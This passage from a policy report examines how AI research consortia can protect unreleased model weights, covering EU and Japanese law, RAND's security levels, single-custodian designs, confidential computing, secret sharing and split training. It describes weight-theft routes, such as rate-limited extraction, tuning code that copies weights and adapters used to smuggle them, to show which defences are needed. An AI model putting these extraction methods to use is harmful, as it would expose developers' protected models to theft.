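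It is unknown whether any public consortium received a request. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes them as selected developers of the most advanced models. In October the EU's digital commissioner named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a consortium. The training runs in the table are small, so the Commission is unlikely to have asked a consortium about systemic risk, though it could still ask about copyright.

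### NIS2 and research organisations

NIS2, a 2022 EU directive on network security, applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including research, regardless of how powerful their models are. An organisation counts as a research organisation only if its primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. Educational institutions do not count unless a member state chooses to include them.

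The rules can therefore cover some of a consortium's partners and not others. Fraunhofer is plausibly covered because it does much of its research for industry. TU Dresden would normally be outside the research category because it is a university. Cloud and data-centre companies have their own categories, so a host such as IONOS is very likely covered. Whether a publicly funded supercomputing centre is covered depends on its legal status, its services and national law.

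A covered organisation must manage the risks to its computer systems, including by controlling access, keeping an inventory of its assets and attending to the security of its suppliers. These measures would help protect a checkpoint, but the directive has no rule specific to weights. An organisation could comply and still let every member of a compute project read the checkpoint directory.

NIS2 also requires an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Whether an incident is significant depends on disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Someone who secretly copied a model a month before its free release might cause none of these. Germany's law implementing NIS2 took effect only in December 2025, after OpenGPT-X had ended.

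### Sending weights or know-how abroad

Export-control law can require a licence before someone sends sensitive technology to another country. The EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, treats an electronic transfer outside the EU as an export, and making a file available to someone outside the EU can also count. If a researcher in Edinburgh or at Carnegie Mellon could download EuroLLM checkpoints from Barcelona, that access could have been an export even if nobody sent them a file.

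Exporters normally need a licence only for listed technology. The EU's 2025 control list has no entry for the weights of a general-purpose language model, and Japan's list does not appear to have one either. A transfer of unlisted technology can still need a licence if the exporter knows, or the authorities warn it, that the recipient may use the technology for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. This rule is unlikely to apply to the consortium models so far, but it could matter more if a partner tuned a model on restricted weapons data or passed on detailed technical knowledge from a sensitive field.

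Even if the EU listed such weights, a general authorisation already covers most listed exports to several close partner countries, including Norway, Iceland, the UK, the US and Japan. It would probably cover exports to TrustLLM's Norwegian and Icelandic partners, subject to its conditions.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act also controls some transfers of technology inside the country, when the recipient is a non-resident or is under strong foreign influence, so nationality alone is a poor guide to whether a transfer is controlled. LLM-jp's members include a university in Abu Dhabi, and ABCI has a check sheet for non-residents. If weights became a listed technology, giving a member read access could require permission even if the file stayed in Japan.

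Both systems have exemptions for basic scientific research and largely exempt technology that is already public. Publishing a model therefore removes most export questions about its weights, but a consortium cannot assume that a checkpoint is exempt now because it will be released later. Export law also regulates who receives the checkpoint, but a licence does not guarantee that the recipient will store it safely.

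### Japan's AI law and guideline

Japan has no equivalent of the EU's cybersecurity duty. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets out principles, establishes a government Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, and calls for research bodies and companies to cooperate with national policy. The government can investigate problems and give advice, but the Act contains no fines for a developer that protects its weights badly. It also has no training threshold like the EU's.

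On 19 December 2025 the headquarters adopted the guideline that LLM-jp asks users of its models to follow. The guideline's title covers research and development as well as use, so its subject includes LLM-jp's own work. But the guideline is voluntary, so any security advice in it does not bind NII or the universities as a statute or contract would. LLM-jp's request to its users also does not show how the project stores checkpoints before release.

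NII could make security advice binding within the project by writing it into the conditions for an account on the training machines. It is unknown whether NII has done so.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Responsible party | Does it require protection of unreleased weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Provider, usually the consortium's coordinator | Yes, on the Commission's reading, from the start of the main training run |
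| Code of Practice, security commitment | A provider signs the Safety and Security chapter and has a systemic-risk model | The signatory | Yes, unless a more capable model is already public |
| AI Act, ordinary model duties | A general-purpose model goes on the EU market | Provider | No |
| NIS2 | An organisation meets the sector and size rules | Each covered organisation | Only as part of protecting its systems in general |
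| EU dual-use regulation | Export of listed technology, or a known weapons or military risk | Exporter | No, but it may require a licence before a transfer |
| Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Transfer of controlled technology abroad or to certain people in Japan | Whoever transfers it | No, but it may require permission before a transfer |
| AI Promotion Act and the 2025 guideline | AI research, development or use in Japan | Research bodies, companies and users | No binding requirement |

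## Ways to train together without giving every partner a copy

Most consortia are legally free to decide how to protect unreleased weights. The most detailed public guide is RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with about 30 security and AI experts. RAND offers its recommendations to AI companies as a starting point, not a formal standard. A consortium can adopt the cheaper recommendations and also organise its work so that fewer partners need a copy of the weights.

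### RAND's five security levels

Each level, from SL1 to SL5, is meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the level before it, and includes all the measures of the levels below. The attackers and measures in the table come from RAND. The assessment of which measures a university consortium could manage is an inference, and the answer depends on the computing centre, since a large one may already have a security team on call.

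| Level | Attackers it should stop | Within reach of a consortium | Probably out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Personal accounts, multi-factor login, a log of who opened the weights | Little |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, encrypted storage, regular searches for stray copies | Security staff available day and night |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few storage sites, short access lists, several approvals for each copy | Machines shared with no other organisation, at least 24 security staff, staff screening every six months |
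| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Perhaps hardware-protected computing | Physically separate storage, special hardware on every outside connection |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nothing practical | Nearly everything: RAND thought no one could reach this level in 2024 |

Even the lowest level prohibits shared accounts, so the shared training account in LLM-jp's instructions would not meet it. SL2 also prohibits keeping weights on laptops, but according to *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, AI companies sometimes still had weights on researchers' own machines.

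SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for an organisation at that level. This gap matters more in a consortium, where people with access may work for several employers. RAND generally advises finishing one level before investing in the next, but short access lists and double approvals require little investment, so a consortium has good reason to adopt them early.

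At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on a machine that restricts how much data comes out. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's limits would hardly constrain most consortia. An estimated 20 to 50 people had access at LLM-jp in 2024, which would fit within the two larger limits.

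RAND also wants to stop authorised users from reading the weights file directly. Users could instead call functions that accept and return text, or run any code on a machine with a strict output limit. Output limits protect small models much less well. RAND's example of 400 KB per hour allows about 3.5 GB per year, so a terabyte of weights would take nearly 300 years to extract. But a 7-billion-parameter model takes up only 3.5 GB when compressed to 4 bits per weight, so a thief could extract all of it in a year. Keeping the loss to 1% a year, another of RAND's examples, would require a limit of about 4 KB per hour for that model, or roughly a page of text.

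### A ten-partner project with one custodian

This example uses the same ten partners as the earlier illustration of the EU contracts to show what a redesign would change. Partners A and B train a 7-billion-parameter model at an outside computing centre, C tunes it, D evaluates it, E builds a chatbot, and F to J collect text or run workshops. Suppose C, D and E each download the weights to their own servers. The staff numbers below are invented, and there is no documented case of any of the five real consortia using the redesigned arrangement.

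In the redesign, A becomes the custodian. The weights stay at the computing centre, in a directory that only A's five training engineers and the centre's administrators can read. B's engineers still write training code and follow the run's progress, but A's staff start the jobs. B and any other partner with a contractual right to a copy would have to agree to this in advance.

D and E send queries to a server that A runs. They get back text and, for tests that need them, the model's probabilities for possible next words. C sends its training examples and settings to A, the tuning job runs at the centre, and C receives test scores and sample answers.

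C can also receive an adapter, a small file of extra weights. Suppose one of the model's matrices has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. Instead of changing them all, the tuning job can learn two thin matrices, one of 4,096 × 16 and one of 16 × 4,096. Multiplied together, they give a correction the size of the original matrix, but they contain only

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights,

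or about 0.8% as many. The adapter does not work without the original model, so A has to run the combination for C until release. After that, C can add the adapter to the public weights on its own machines.

Every export needs approval from one person at A and one at another partner. A log records the file, its size, the recipient and the reason. A person's permission to read the weights expires each month unless their employer confirms that they still need it. This would end access for people who change jobs, as some did at EuroLLM.

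| | Separate downloads | One custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | 6 | 2 |
| Sites with a copy | 4 | 1 |
| Project staff who can read the weights | 19 | 5 |
| Administrators who can read them | 14 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one theft in a year, at 1% per holder | 5.9% | 2.0% |

Two holders remain because the centre's administrators can still read the disks. If A owned the machine, there would be only one holder. If the project trained at several computing centres, each would normally add another holder.

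The weakest point is the code that runs next to the weights. If C wrote its own tuning program, the program could copy the weights into its output. RAND warns that even a function that returns a single weight is unsafe, because someone can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model. A should therefore supply the tuning program and let C change only the data and a few settings.

A partner could also use adapter files to smuggle out the model. An adapter with 1% as many weights as the model would be about 140 MB, so 25 files of that size could hold a complete copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. The approvers should check the running total for each partner as well as the size of each file.

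### Staff time, delay and lost research

RAND expects its higher security levels to reduce productivity but does not estimate staff time or delay, so the effect on a consortium is unknown. As a rough example, suppose the partners make ten requests a week, and each takes an engineer an hour and a second approver 15 minutes. The reviews would take 12.5 hours a week, about a third of a full-time job. Running the query server might take another half of a job, so the project would need most of one extra full-time post.

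Delay could be a bigger problem. Tuning takes a lot of trial and error, and if C had to wait one working day for approval before each of 20 attempts, it would lose four weeks. A can avoid most of this by approving the tuning program once and letting C rerun it with new data. C would then have to wait only for approval of exports.

Research on the model's internals would suffer most, because researchers record the numbers that pass between a model's layers and often alter the weights to see what happens. RAND acknowledges that popular software for this work does not fit its restricted interfaces, because the software gives users full access to the weights.

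RAND suggests letting approved researchers run their own code but take out only 1 GB of output a month. In a model that passes 4,096 numbers between layers, at 2 bytes each, this would cover about 120,000 tokens from a single layer, enough for a small study but not a large one. The limit is also too loose for a small model, because one researcher could extract the 3.5 GB file in four months. Researchers could instead work in a room with no outside connection, or study an earlier public model. If the consortium does publish the weights, most of this research is only postponed.

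### Hiding the weights from the machine's owner

Ordinary encryption stops protecting a checkpoint once a job decrypts it. Confidential computing is meant to protect the checkpoint while the job is using it. The processor and GPU set aside a protected area that the machine's administrators cannot read. The hardware issues a signed report of which program is running there, so the owner of the weights can check the program before sending anything. The program decrypts the weights only inside the protected area and returns the result.

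RAND says this protects weights properly only if the decryption key is created inside the protected area and never leaves it. The hardware must run only audited code that can output nothing except the model's answers. It must also resist physical tampering, which GPU versions did not do in 2024. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was an important next step, though it was not yet ready for routine use. If it met these conditions, the computing centre would no longer count as a holder in the redesigned project.

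Recent tests suggest that the slowdown from confidential computing can be small but varies widely. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested one machine with Nvidia B200 GPUs, with and without protection. Protection reduced query throughput by only 1–3% on a well-configured system, but by 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so an independent test would be useful. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested a single H100, the type of GPU used to train EuroLLM. Responses took about 21% longer with Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and 27–30% longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion.

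Either result would be acceptable for a server that answers D's test questions. Training is harder to judge because, as Asad and Grunseid found, part of the slowdown depends on how much of the time GPUs spend exchanging encrypted data. A run on hundreds of GPUs exchanges a lot of it, so it could well slow down by more than 3%. It is unknown whether any of the five consortia has used confidential computing.

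### Splitting the key to a stored file

Secret sharing protects a checkpoint that nobody is using, such as a backup. The custodian encrypts the file with a random key and divides the key among several partners so that no one can open the file alone. Splitting the key is easier than splitting the checkpoint because a strong key is only 32 bytes long.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three partners should be able to recover it. The custodian picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line

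*y* = 7 + 4*x*.

A receives (1, 11), B receives (2, 15) and C receives (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, the key. One point isn't enough to find the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same idea with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so a single share reveals nothing.

If each of three partners has an independent 1% chance of a theft each year, giving each partner an ordinary copy creates a 3.0% annual chance that the weights are stolen. With the split key, a thief has to rob at least two partners, which lowers the chance to about 0.03%. This assumes that nobody has kept the original key and that the encrypted file is the only copy of the weights. Two dishonest partners could also open the file together.

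Secret sharing stops protecting the model when two partners combine their shares to run it, because the machine then has ordinary weights in memory. It is therefore a good way to store backups and old checkpoints but can't replace the controls on a live training run.

### Training with only part of the model at each site

The usual method of training across several sites requires a full copy of the weights at each site. If all ten partners trained this way, the project would have at least ten holders, however carefully the custodian protected its own copy.

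Partners can instead divide the model by layers. One participant runs the first few layers and sends the results to the next, who runs the following layers, and so on. Corrections travel back along the same chain, and each participant updates only its own part. No one needs the full model, but a participant who takes different positions over time, or joins under several names, could collect all the parts.

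Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, tried to prevent this by repeatedly changing the parts in ways that cancel out. Suppose two participants hold one weight each, 3 and 5, and the model multiplies its input by both, which is the same as multiplying by 15. The system doubles the first weight to 6 and halves the second to 2.5. The product is still 15, but someone who combines the old 5 with the new 6 gets 30, which is useless. A real model needs to do this with large matrices, so one participant applies a random transformation and the next applies its inverse.

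Long and colleagues measured 1.6% more training time and less than 1% more memory with a change to the parts every 30 seconds. Answering queries took 3% longer and used 10% more GPU memory. These increases come only from changing the parts. A consortium would still have to send data between distant sites at every training step, and a slow partner could delay the others.

The method makes parts of the model from different times incompatible, which implies that participants who pool their parts from the same moment could still rebuild it. With four stages run by four partners, all four would have to cooperate. If one partner secretly ran two stages, three partners would be enough.

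*Unextractable Protocol Models* builds on an idea in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which calls for models that no group can extract with less computing power than training from scratch would take. Its method guarantees less than this against such a group. The 2024 paper contrasts these models with volunteer training, where people train a model together but nothing stops them from taking the weights.

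The five consortia usually plan to publish their models, so a model that nobody could ever assemble would not suit them. If they split the model, they would need a way to combine the parts at release and an agreement on who could start that process. For most of them, a single custodian is simpler and uses tools that computing centres already have.

### A single target for attackers

A custodian might attract more attackers than an ordinary partner would. One break-in there would be enough to steal the weights, as it would have been at any of the original sites. In the ten-partner example, central custody is worse only if the extra attention raises the yearly risk for each of the two remaining holders from 1% to more than about 3%.

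This could happen if the custodian were careless or stored models for many projects. But the consortium can spend its whole security budget on one site instead of four. RAND treats a small number of monitored copies as a precondition for many other controls, because a thief can avoid a well-protected copy by stealing a badly protected one.

Central custody also makes it easier to lose the model through a fire, an accidental deletion or a dispute with the custodian. An encrypted backup at another site would deal with all three, as long as A does not control enough shares of the key to block the others. The partners would also need to see the access log, since otherwise only A could check whether it was following the rules.

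### Learning, open science and know-how

Public consortia are partly meant to teach people to train large models, but central custody would keep most partners away from the main run. Students can practise on small models or on public checkpoints such as Prelude's, but they wouldn't learn how to recover a large run when it fails. The custodian could offer people from other partners temporary places on the training team, with access that ends when they leave. Their home institutions might then count as holders for that period, so there would have to be few places.

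For many models, the full scheme isn't worth the trouble. OpenEuroLLM published checkpoints while Prelude was still training, and Teuken was no better than models anyone could download. Named access lists, with leavers removed promptly, would have been enough for either. The extra post and the approvals make more sense for a model clearly better than the public alternatives, or one the consortium may decide to withhold.

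Most of the know-how can also still spread under central custody. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion RAND study published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways that knowledge of training methods could leak. This knowledge exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories, so nobody can keep it all on one guarded server. Some valuable ideas can be explained in a short conversation, and the experts worried most about human routes such as casual remarks and conference talks.

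A public consortium often exists to share know-how that a company would try to keep from leaking. A partner that never receives the weights can still read the training code, see which settings failed and discuss the results with the people who ran the job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an organisation may reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its methods. That would suit an academic consortium, because the stricter levels they describe for protecting know-how include limits on travel, remote work and publications.

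Training know-how is harder to use than weights, because using it also requires data, engineers and computing power. But a consortium partner may have all of these, and one with its own supercomputer allocation might be able to repeat a training run like EuroLLM-22B's.

A consortium that withheld a model because of a dangerous ability might therefore need to do more than guard the weights. It would also need to find out which part of the recipe produced the ability, perhaps a particular dataset, and share that part only with the people who needed it. The rest of the code and documentation could stay open.
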